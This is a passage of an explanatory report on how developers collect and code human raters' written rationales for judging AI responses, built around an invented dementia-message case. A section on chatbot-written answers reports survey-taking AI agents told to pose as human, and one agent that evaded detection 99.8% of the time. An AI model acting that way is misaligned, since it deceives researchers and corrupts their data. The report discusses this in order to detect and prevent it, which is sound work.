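# Collecting and coding written rationales from human raters of AI responses

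## What is a written rationale, and why ask for one when raters split?

Companies that build AI assistants write down how they want those assistants to behave. OpenAI has published versions of its document, the Model Spec, since 2024, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on principles it calls a constitution. Here, a *principle* is one written rule from such a document. To test whether a principle works, or to gather training data, a developer shows people a user's request with one or more AI responses and asks them to judge the responses. These people are *raters*, and each judgment, such as "acceptable" or "response A is better", is a *verdict*. A written *rationale* is a rater's free-text explanation of the verdict.

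Raters often disagree, even about everyday requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets of AI responses, for which earlier releases gave only one merged label per item. Raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four raters compared each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per pair. A case is a *split* when substantial numbers of raters give opposing verdicts.

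The usual practice is to keep the majority's verdict and drop the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models, which predict the response raters will prefer and are used to train assistants. These models favored one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Keeping the full count of verdicts would preserve the split but not explain it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that a bare choice between two responses hides how the rater balanced conflicting principles and gives little guidance on how to judge a differently worded response. In their example, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate, and three principles apply: be accurate about medical concerns, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. A rater who puts accuracy first will prefer a different answer from one who puts reducing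 anxiety first, even though both endorse all three principles, and the dataset records only which answer each rater picked.

This report uses a similar invented case from here on. A user asks an assistant to write a message telling her father, who has dementia, that his late wife is "out shopping". The assistant writes it. The principle is that the assistant should not help deceive a third party in a way that damages that person. Of 20 raters, 12 accept the response and 8 object.

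A developer who sees a 12 to 8 split learns little more than that the principle did not settle the case. The eight may think the lie wrongs the old man however gently his daughter tells it, or they may accept kind lies but expect this one to upset him. The developer should respond quite differently to these two objections.

### Free text, highlights and tick-boxes

Researchers can ask raters for a reason in several ways. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations for labels and sorted the explanations into free text, highlights and structured forms (free text with constraints, such as a required set of inference rules). To make a highlight, a person marks the words in the material that support the label. One example pairs a sentence about a white race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around his yard, and the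 label is "contradiction". A highlight marks the relevant words in the two sentences, while the free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", adds a fact that neither sentence states.

Judgments in hard cases about AI behavior nearly always depend on something outside the material. A rater who accepts the dementia message and a rater who objects to it could both highlight "late wife" and "out shopping". Tan (2021) argues in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that highlighted evidence does not explain a label, because it doesn't show how the evidence leads to that label.

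Tick-boxes have a different weakness. Each rater picks from a list of reasons the researcher wrote in advance, which makes the answers easy to count, but raters can't tick a reason the researcher didn't think of. A tick beside "honesty" also doesn't show whether the rater thinks the response was dishonest or thinks honesty should give way here. Free text usually shows which the rater meant, but someone has to read and label it.

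A machine can label the rationales after they are collected. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected free-text comments on AI responses that people had liked or disliked, then used a language model to mark whether each comment contained each reason on a list. The final list of reasons for liking a response had 25 entries. Labels like these can be counted as easily as tick-box answers, and anyone who doubts one can check it against the original comment.

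### Four sources of a split

The *source* of a split is whatever causes it. Four sources matter here because each needs a different remedy. The sample rationales come from four of the twenty imaginary raters.

| Source | Sample rationale | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "I took 'damages' to mean losing money or getting hurt. A white lie from his daughter isn't that, so the rule doesn't come into it." | Accepts | Reword the principle |
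| Facts | "He'll sit waiting for her to come home and be frantic by evening. This will make him worse." | Objects | Settle the fact |
| Values | "Maybe it does calm him down. He still has a right to the truth about his own wife." | Objects | Deliberate, or allow for plural values |
| Task error | "If his wife is out shopping, I don't see the problem with telling him so." | Accepts | Fix the task |

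*Ambiguity* means that raters read the principle, or the case, differently. Raters can split, for example, when one reads "damages" narrowly and others count the deception itself as damage. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often this can happen. Three AI models were given the whole OpenAI Model Spec, and each judged whether 5,000 responses complied. Agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. OpenAI's o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Zhang, Sleight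 and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they checked to different interpretations rather than oversight. Because these raters were models, the 0.42 should not be applied to people, but human raters would face the same ambiguous wording. The remedy is to reword the principle or, if raters read the case differently, to add the missing detail. OpenAI evidently rewords its principles routinely, since its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists, among the usual prompts for a revision, ambiguities "where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior".

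In a split over *facts*, the raters read the principle the same way and care about the same things, but some expect the father to settle down and forget, while others expect him to wait at the window. Rewording the principle won't resolve this. The raters need evidence, either from research on dementia care or from the daughter, who knows what happened last time.

Raters split over *values* when they put different weights on what matters. In the 1940s, the philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished these two sources of disagreement, calling them disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a union and a company disagree in attitude because the union wants higher wages and the company opposes them. They may also disagree in belief, about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company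 can afford. Stevenson thought that most moral disputes mix both, and that a dispute may persist even when the two sides agree on every fact. For example, John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous; John agrees that it is dangerous and wants to play anyway. The rater who wrote "maybe it does calm him down" is in John's position, since a study proving that such messages soothe people with dementia would not change that rater's judgment.

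Deliberation might help, since raters sometimes change their views after hearing each other's arguments. If they still disagree, the developer can pick a side and say so, or let the assistant's behavior vary with what users want. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which gathered rankings and written justifications from about 1,000 people, acknowledged that some disagreements expose tradeoffs where "no single default will satisfy everyone".

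*Task error* covers misreading and carelessness. The rater in the table missed the word "late". In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) call this kind of disagreement noise. They distinguish it from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience and which researchers should keep and study. To reduce noise, they recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. At close to that rate, a couple of the verdicts in a 12-to-8 split may be noise.

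*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) offers some evidence on whether it matters if a developer applies the wrong remedy. People rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, and each item got two scores, one for how unsure individual raters were and one for how much raters disagreed with each other. For the tenth of items with the most individual uncertainty, adding context reduced that uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. For the tenth with the most disagreement, new guidelines written after deliberation reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%. But adding context to every item raised disagreement by 2.06% and 3.54%, apparently because the extra information gave people more to differ about. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the item lowered both individual uncertainty and disagreement, though the gain was not statistically significant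 when the average included items that had received no remedy.

These effects are modest, and the tasks were much simpler than the dementia case. Chen and Zhang's "disagreement" also combines vague instructions with differing perspectives, so a developer could not tell from a high score whether to rewrite the principle or to accept that people want different things. A written reason might help the developer tell which.

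### How other taxonomies divide the ground

Researchers who study annotation have published many lists of the causes of disagreement. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) agrees that these lists overlap heavily in their top-level categories, while their lower levels are specific to the task. Valerio Basile and colleagues (2021) name the annotator, the data and the context. Marta Sandri and colleagues (2023), working on offensive language, list sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Xu and Jurgens sort causes into data, task and annotator factors. Nearly all of these lists, then, cover carelessness, unclear material and differences between people.

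The two papers sort the causes of disagreement for different purposes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, want to know whether more information, time or expertise would reduce a disagreement, and they add a category for true randomness. Xu and Jurgens want to know whether variation is systematic enough for a model to learn. They also warn that causes interact. For example, raters with different backgrounds may read an ambiguous phrase differently, in which case "data" and "annotator" are both correct labels for the cause.

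None of these lists has a top-level heading for disputed facts. The nearest is Sandri's "missing information". The heading is probably absent because most of this work concerns labels for existing text, which seldom depend on what will happen next. The main reason to give facts their own category is that raters constantly have to consider what will happen next when they judge whether an assistant should have helped someone.

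*Diverging Preferences* is the closest of these studies to this report's subject because its raters judged AI responses. Its taxonomy lists ten causes of disagreement. The most common was verbosity, which played a part in 38% of the divergent MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. But the authors inferred the causes by reading the examples. When three of them labeled the same examples separately, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), so even specialists with the full text find it hard to infer other people's reasons.

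### Where ambiguity runs into values

The distinction between ambiguity and values is the least secure in the four-way division. Suppose the developer clarifies "damages" by defining it as causing distress or material loss. All twenty raters now read the word the same way, and if the father stays calm, the message passes. But the developer has also made a choice between values, by rejecting the view that a lie can wrong a man without distressing him.

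Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found this problem in the Model Spec's instruction to "assume an objective point of view". On a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed social equity and another stressed the market. Both broke the instruction. Because what counts as objective is itself subjective, as they observe, a dictionary definition would not have helped.

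Over-defining a word can also lead coders to agree on something other than what most people mean by it. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programs by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Trying to clarify a disagreement is often the quickest way to find out what kind it is. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. If raters readily accept a new definition, the trouble was probably wording, but if they argue about the definition, they probably disagree about values.

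### Two questions inside "why?"

Raters asked "Why did you judge so?" can say what led them to the verdict or what supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in favor of it (a *normative* reason), and it may also be the reason she acts on (her *motivating* reason). A corrupt Chancellor might instead act because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The obesity argument would be just as good, but it would not be why she acted. The entry also describes reasons that explain what a person did without favoring it or motivating the person. Tiredness, for example, might explain a harsh verdict in this way.

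The same gap can occur with raters. Suppose the family of one of the eight objectors once lied to her about a parent's illness, and that memory settled her verdict before she had thought about principles. She writes that the father has a right to the truth. That may be an excellent justification, but as an account of what caused her verdict it is wrong, or at best incomplete. The *stated reason* is the consideration a rater writes down; the *operative reason* is the one that led to the verdict, so that changing it would have changed the verdict.

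The way a researcher phrases the question affects which of these raters give. Tan notes that "why does this item have this label?" is too open-ended to be useful, so researchers ask narrower questions, which differ between studies. For film reviews, one team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and another asked for all the words reflecting the sentiment. Tan also stresses that people can judge well without being able to explain their judgment. For example, most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can say in detail why.

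A developer who wants good arguments about how a principle should read may need only the justification, whatever produced the verdict. Finding the source of a split requires the operative reasons, because the remedies in the table work only on those, and psychologists have long doubted that people can report them reliably. For example, one rater predicted that the father would be frantic by evening. If that prediction moved the verdict, good evidence that he stays calm should change the objection to an acceptance. If the rater was going to object anyway and thought of the prediction afterwards, even conclusive evidence will leave the count at 12 to 8.

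## How are raters asked for reasons, and does asking change the verdict?

A developer who wants to know why 12 raters accepted the dementia message and 8 objected has to decide when to ask them, what to ask and how much effort to demand. Three published collections of judgments on AI responses took quite different approaches.

The largest collection is Meta's Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). In it, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, picking the best of four responses each time. They explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, scored the responses on a slider and commented at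 the end. The third collection is small, with 1,242 comparisons by 15 experienced annotators. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes it, along with the contest, in which AI systems tried to predict which response people prefer, and why.

| | Community Alignment | PRISM | ELOQUENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Best of four responses | A score for each response | Better of two on each of five criteria |
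| Reason | At each turn, for part of the data | Once per conversation | With each comparison |
| Hourly pay | $28 to $90 | £9 | About $15 |
| Checks on the reasons | Graded audits, removals | Discouraged AI-written text | Team leader read the work and gave feedback |

### How often to ask, and whether to insist

After conversations that averaged 3.4 turns, PRISM asked participants for "feedback on the conversation as whole", and then what an ideal interaction would look like, what was good, what was bad, what was missing and what they would change. The answers averaged only 29 words for all of these questions. One participant complained that the model never asked anything back, since "a conversation is a back and forth". That remark is useful to a designer, but it doesn't explain why the person scored one response above another. Community Alignment's explanations are attached to a choice.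 For example, one person preferred Response D partly for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Finding out why raters disagree requires reasons tied to verdicts in this way.

Written reasons cost more to collect than bare verdicts. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, and few people can give a new reason each time. Meta required an explanation at every turn of ten training tasks, and after that for only 28% of annotations. A developer with less money could collect bare verdicts first and ask for reasons only on the cases where raters disagreed. It would be safer to ask new raters about those cases than to ask the original raters to recall their reasoning a week later.

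An optional box takes even less work, but most people leave it empty. PRISM's opening survey let people name any other quality they wanted in an AI, and 332 of the 1,500 did. At that rate, about 4 of the 20 raters in the dementia case would give a reason. If objectors are more likely to write, the developer might read four objections and learn nothing about why the twelve who accepted did so.

Requiring a reason has the opposite problem, because raters who don't have one will make one up. An "I can't say why" button would let these raters answer honestly, and the developer should count how many press it.

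### Ready-made reasons and free text

PRISM also asked people to rate ready-made reasons. After each conversation, they rated how well their favorite response had done on qualities such as being well written, and then how important each quality had been to their choice, on items of the form "I chose this response *because* it was well-written". The two sets of ratings correlated strongly for every quality except safety. Both correlated only weakly with what the same people had said in the opening survey about which qualities matter. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlations. The strong correlations are a bigger concern for anyone collecting reasons. People who thought a response was well written generally also said they chose it for that reason, which may be true, but a slider makes it easy to agree that any merit of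 a response was a reason for choosing it.

The ELOQUENT annotators chose which response was better on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and were told to judge each criterion independently. They could also answer that both responses were good or both bad. These ratings can reveal a tradeoff before the rater writes anything. Suppose the dementia message were paired with a polite refusal. A rater who marks the refusal as more truthful but the message as better overall has given something more weight than truth, and can use the written explanation to say what. But ready-made lists usually leave something out, and none of these five criteria directly covers what an assistant owes to a person outside the conversation. A rater who thinks the father is wronged would have to put that under "safety" or leave it for the text box.

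### Language, length and audits

About two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, but Meta asked for every explanation in English so that the labeling company's managers could audit them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people who speak no English. The rule probably also made the explanations less detailed. A rater who finds one Italian response slightly more polite than another may not know enough English to describe the difference, and will just write "more polite". It would be better to let raters write in their own language, then translate the explanations for the auditors and keep the originals for any dispute about meaning.

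Designers must also decide whether raters can still see the responses while they write. The ELOQUENT interface kept the prompt and both responses on the screen, beside the text field. When the responses are visible, raters are less likely to misremember them and can quote the sentence they object to, so coders don't have to guess which one they mean. But raters can also search the text for a respectable reason that played no part in their verdict. Hiding the responses would make that harder, but it would also make the answers vaguer. Keeping them visible seems better, as long as nobody treats precise detail as proof that a reason influenced the verdict. People sometimes explain in detail a choice they never made (choice blindness).

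Minimum lengths stop raters from typing "good", but they can demand more than people naturally write. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a survey about drones and privacy, the median answer that people appeared to have written themselves was 12 words long. "It's a lie and he'd be hurt if he knew" is a complete reason in ten words. A rater who must reach 50 will add considerations to fill the space, and a coder will then count them as though they mattered. Having a person read a sample of the rationales is slower than enforcing a minimum length, but it works better.

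Meta audited raters' explanations on a large scale. During annotator training, auditors graded the explanations from more than a thousand conversations as high, medium or low quality. A group of 500 annotators could move on to the main task only if at least 85% of its explanations were medium or better. Meta later dropped annotators who kept writing poor explanations, pasted their feedback or seemed to be using AI. In all, it removed more than 350 people for failing various checks more than once. Such audits should catch raters who submit the same sentence repeatedly, but they may also teach raters what auditors like. Meta's auditors wanted detailed reasoning, so they could easily mistake a rater with one short, decisive reason for a lazy one.

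### Wordings that keep the sources apart

Asked only to "please explain your answer", a rater might write "He shouldn't be lied to". That could come from someone who reads "damages" as including deception, from one who expects the father to find out, or from one who thinks a kind lie is wrong whatever follows. Separate questions can pull these apart. For the dementia case they might run like this:

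- **Reading of the principle:** "In your own words, what does this rule forbid? Does writing this message break it? Which words in the rule decided that for you?"
- **Factual belief:** "What do you think the father will do and feel in the hours after he reads the message? How sure are you, and what are you basing this on?"
- **Weighing:** "What is the best argument against your verdict? Why didn't it change your mind?"

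The weighing question covers the losing consideration as well as the winning one, because a rater who names only the winner hasn't shown any weighing. A rater who sees no reason to lie might write "He has a right to the truth," whereas "It would spare him a bad afternoon, but he has a right to the truth" shows what the rater was willing to give up. The factual question is about the father and doesn't mention harm, because "Will the message harm him?" would reintroduce the disputed reading of "damages."

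These questions will get a prediction from every rater, including those who hadn't thought about the father's afternoon until they read the form. An open question should therefore come first, on its own page: "What made you accept this response, or object to it?" A prediction that a rater volunteers there is better evidence that it mattered than the same prediction given on request. Filling in four text boxes for every case would also tire raters, so the full set is best saved for cases on which they have already disagreed.

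### Does giving reasons change the judgment?

The best-known evidence that asking for reasons can change a verdict is a study of strawberry jam. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the rest filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The control group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts', compared with 0.11 for the students who gave reasons. In a second experiment, students chose among psychology courses for the following term. Those who had analyzed their reasons were less likely to pick the courses that earlier students had rated highly.

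Wilson and colleagues (1993) followed this up in *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* by letting students take home either an art print, such as a Monet, or a humorous poster. Of the students who first described why they liked or disliked the posters, 36% took a humorous one, compared with 5% of those who did not. When the researchers telephoned three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their choice than the others.

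According to Wilson, people asked for reasons give the ones that are easy to put into words. For example, it's easier to say that a cartoon is funny than to say what is good about a Monet. After writing these reasons down, people adopt the attitude the reasons imply, but their original feeling returns later.

The jam study was small, but later work supports its finding for some kinds of task. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000), giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon.

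Rating AI responses involves both kinds of task. Deciding which of two condolence messages is warmer is like tasting jam, and a rater who has to justify the answer may switch to the message whose virtues are easier to describe, such as being longer or listing three resources. Deciding whether a rule's wording covers a case is more like the Amazon question, and the effort of writing may help. The dementia case has something of each. It is much easier to write "It's a lie" than to put into words a sense that the daughter knows her father and is being gentle with him. If raters had to write their reasons before giving a verdict, a few of the 12 might join the 8.

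If asking for reasons changed the verdicts, nobody could say whether it made them worse, because the dementia case has no equivalent of the expert rankings that Wilson and Schooler used for comparison. But a developer trying to explain a split would still have a problem, because the reasons would be for verdicts that asking had helped to produce.

Recording the verdict before asking for the reason keeps the request from influencing a rater's verdict on the first case. But by the second case, the rater knows the request is coming and can prepare for it.

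The effect of asking raters for reasons depends on who will read them. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on people who expect to have to justify themselves. They found that this expectation makes people think harder and more self-critically only if they learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people decided than with what they decided. People who know the audience's view tend to drift toward it, and those who have already committed themselves mostly put their effort into defending what they said.

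Meta met some of these conditions. It told annotators to ignore what "the company or others might value", and the auditors graded the quality of an explanation rather than the choice itself. The conditions are harder to meet for a developer that shows raters its own principle and then asks whether a response complies, because raters can guess that the developer wants the principle followed.

Asking for the reason first may therefore shift the verdict, while asking for the verdict first makes the reason more likely to be a defense of it. Verdict-first suits a developer who wants to explain an existing split, and reason-first suits one who wants raters' considered judgment on how a principle should read. A simple improvement on either is to ask for the verdict and then the reason, let the rater revise the verdict, and keep both versions. The developer can then see if, say, 3 of the 20 raters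 changed their minds while writing, which neither order would show alone.

Some researchers have asked raters for reasons in the hope of improving their verdicts. Tyler McDonnell and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some also had to copy the passage that supported their judgment. Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. Over about 10,000 judgments, the workers who supplied passages were more reliable, and once they had some practice, the extra step added almost no time.

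This doesn't contradict the jam study, because the workers copied text instead of analyzing their feelings, and copying a supporting passage required them to look at the page. The researchers also had expert judgments to measure the workers against. Quoting should also help with similar errors among raters of AI responses. A rater who had to quote the deciding words would probably have noticed "late wife". There is much less reason to expect quoting to help when raters disagree over values, where greater agreement might only mean that everyone had quoted the same striking phrase.

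A developer can measure the effect directly by asking a random half of the raters for reasons and comparing the verdicts of the two halves. If asking lowered acceptance from 60% to 50%, each half would need about 390 raters for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Meta asked for explanations on only part of the comparisons in Community Alignment, so the existing data might already show the effect if Meta chose those comparisons at random.

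### When a chatbot writes the reason

All of this assumes that raters write their own rationales, but many people who take online surveys now get a chatbot to write their free-text answers. In 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* estimated that workers on MTurk had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries they wrote of medical abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated around 30% for the same task on Prolific, a platform geared to academic research. AI use may be lower on questions of opinion, because summarizing is tedious for people and easy for chatbots. Still, 34% of the Prolific users whom Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. Fewer than 10% did so very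 frequently, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024).

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin logged copying and pasting during their drone survey and also asked participants whether they had used AI. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open question, and anyone who admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. Both groups earned $15 an hour and had approval ratings above 98%, so for a developer the choice of platform probably matters more than the rate of pay.

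A newer concern is that AI agents complete entire surveys for participants, and estimates of how often this happens differ. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on MTurk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Even the detected agents behaved more like traditional bots than like language models. Stephanie Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Depending on the platform, between 6% and 41% of participants failed their AI tests, compared with 2.4% of humans tested in person.

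Prolific funded Gordon's study and supplied its detection tool. Outsiders can't check the result without access to the tool, as the political scientist Sean Westwood objected in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood had built a survey-taking agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. For now, real people pasting in answers are probably a bigger concern than agents for a developer who recruits from a well-run platform. That could change quickly, because Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues ran survey-taking agents on their own computer for no more than the cost of electricity (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026).

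AI-written answers resemble one another. On a 0-to-100 measure of sameness, Veselovsky and colleagues scored AI-written summaries at 45.6 and human ones at 27.1. Zulkey reports that people's own answers used more concrete and emotional language than the chatbots' neutral, abstract ones. The most troubling result for coding rationales comes from Xu and Malkin, who coded answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. Suspected AI answers raised a median of four themes, and the others a median of one. Requests to delete data were nearly three times as common in people's answers as in the chatbots'.

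If half the raters in the dementia case pasted in their reasons, those who accept and those who object could all submit a paragraph about compassion, honesty, dignity and the father's well-being. A coder would find the same four considerations on both sides and conclude that nothing divides them. The pasted text would have replaced reasons such as "He'll be frantic by evening", which might have shown that the raters disagreed about facts.

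#### What works against it

Asking people directly not to use AI helps a little. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the instruction "in your own words" had no clear effect, but a direct request, combined with showing the text as an image to prevent copying, cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. However, among summaries that appeared to be human-written, those written after a direct request kept fewer of the original's key terms. In Xu and Malkin's Prolific groups, suspected use fell from 8% to zero after a similar request, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

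Blocking copy and paste is a more doubtful measure. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to be using AI. About 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, though the two groups may overlap. Blocking also prevents researchers from seeing who tries to paste, which is the best evidence of AI use, so Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it. Fast completion is not a reliable sign of AI use, since the participants they suspected took, if anything, longer over the survey than everyone else.

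Reading the answers is still a fairly good way to spot AI-written ones. Two researchers who read Xu and Malkin's responses suspected 17.9% of them, and copy-and-paste records or the person's own admission supported 80% of those suspicions. But readers also miss some. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen AI-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had overlooked them.

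Commercial agents are often honest about being AI. When Xu and Malkin's survey asked for human answers only, Claude and Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent finished 7 of 30. Claude and Perplexity also nearly always admitted to being AI when asked. However, someone who wants an agent to complete a survey can choose one that won't refuse. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues instructed nine agents to pose as human. Each failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Their written answers distinguished them from people more clearly than their timing or their answers on rating scales. Asking for written rationales may therefore help detect agents, although the models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current ones may well write more like people.

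Detection addresses chatbot use only after it has happened, and some people have innocent reasons for it. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, the most common reason for using AI was needing help to express one's thoughts, and many users said they used it when instructions were unclear. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) add translation as a reason in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, so Meta's English-only rule may have led some annotators to use tools that could get them removed. A developer can remove much of the temptation to use AI by asking one clear question, accepting an answer in any language and telling raters that a single sentence is enough, even with typos.

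## How are rationales turned into codes?

A developer can read the 20 rationales on the dementia message in a few minutes. But if 200 raters each write about 50 cases, they produce 10,000 rationales, and anyone who skims that many will mostly remember the vivid ones. Researchers instead count reasons by attaching *codes*, which are labels for the considerations a rationale invokes. A *codebook* lists the codes with their definitions, examples and rules for applying them. The people or language models that attach the codes are called *coders*.

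### Drafting the codebook

The developer first has to choose the unit, meaning the stretch of text that gets its own set of codes. If coders label every sentence, a point that a rater repeats three times is counted three times. The whole rationale is usually the better unit because the aim is to compare raters. If the form had separate questions about the principle, the facts and the weighing, each answer can be its own unit.

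The codes can come from a theory or from the rationales themselves. Codes from a theory make results comparable between studies, but they may miss reasons that raters give. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used both sources. They asked 136 people whether photographs of things like damaged goods were real or AI-generated, and collected 1,574 written reasons. They started with ten predefined codes, such as inconsistent lighting, and added three more after reading a pilot sample of 200 reasons. One of these covers appeals to personal or professional knowledge, which a list of visual flaws would miss. For the dementia case, codes based on theory would cover honesty, harm and respect. Reading a sample might add a code for "his daughter knows him best", if the sample includes enough rationales from both sides.

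Each code then needs a definition and some examples close to its boundary. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used entries with five fields, which would look something like this for the code "any lie damages him":

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The rater holds that being deceived damages the father in itself, whatever he goes on to feel or do |
| Example | "Tricking him does him harm even if he never finds out." |
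| Near-hit (the code applies, though it may not seem to) | "He loses something every time they make up a story for him." |
| Near-miss (the code seems to apply, but doesn't) | "He'd be hurt if he knew." (The damage depends on his finding out.) |
| Non-example | "The assistant should just do what she asks." |

Coders seldom differ over the plain example, so the near-hit and the near-miss are the most useful fields.

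A rationale can have several codes. For example, "It would spare him a bad afternoon, but he has a right to the truth" needs at least two. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef allowed between one and three per reason. Limiting the number of codes and marking the main one stops a long answer that covers many points from outweighing a short answer that makes one. This matters more now that some raters paste in chatbot text, which tends to raise several themes.

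### Older schemes for moral reasons

Psychologists have coded moral reasons for decades, and a developer can borrow their methods. In Lawrence Kohlberg's best-known interview question, people say whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford that might save his dying wife, and why. Scorers using *The Measurement of Moral Judgment*, the manual that Anne Colby and Kohlberg published in 1987, break each interview into separate judgments. For each judgment, they note which side it supports, which value it appeals to (such as life or property) and why the person thinks that value matters, before matching it to a stage of moral development.

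Recording the value a rater appeals to separately from the reason for caring about it is useful. Two raters may both appeal to honesty, one because lies get found out and the other because a father deserves respect. Sorting the reasons into stages of maturity is less useful, since a developer who wants to explain why raters disagree doesn't need to grade one side's reasons as more mature.

Social domain theory, which Elliot Turiel and others developed from the 1970s, separates moral concerns such as welfare and fairness from social convention and personal choice. Researchers who use it sort justifications into categories such as harm to others, fairness, authority and rules, custom, and personal preference. For a developer, the most valuable distinction is between objecting that a message hurts someone and objecting that a rule forbids it. A rater who objects only because the developer's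 principle forbids the message would presumably stop objecting if the developer changed the principle.

Newer studies use shorter lists of codes. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) adapts ten principles from the philosophers W. D. Ross and Robert Audi, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, gratitude and respect. *MFTCXplain* (2025) uses moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its coders labeled online comments in several languages and agreed well on every category in the Portuguese set (kappas above 0.60).

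People can evidently apply broad moral codes consistently, but a broad code may hide disagreement between raters. For example, "It'll calm him down" and "he'll be frantic by evening" are both about care, but the raters who wrote them reached opposite verdicts.

### Recording stance and hiding the verdict

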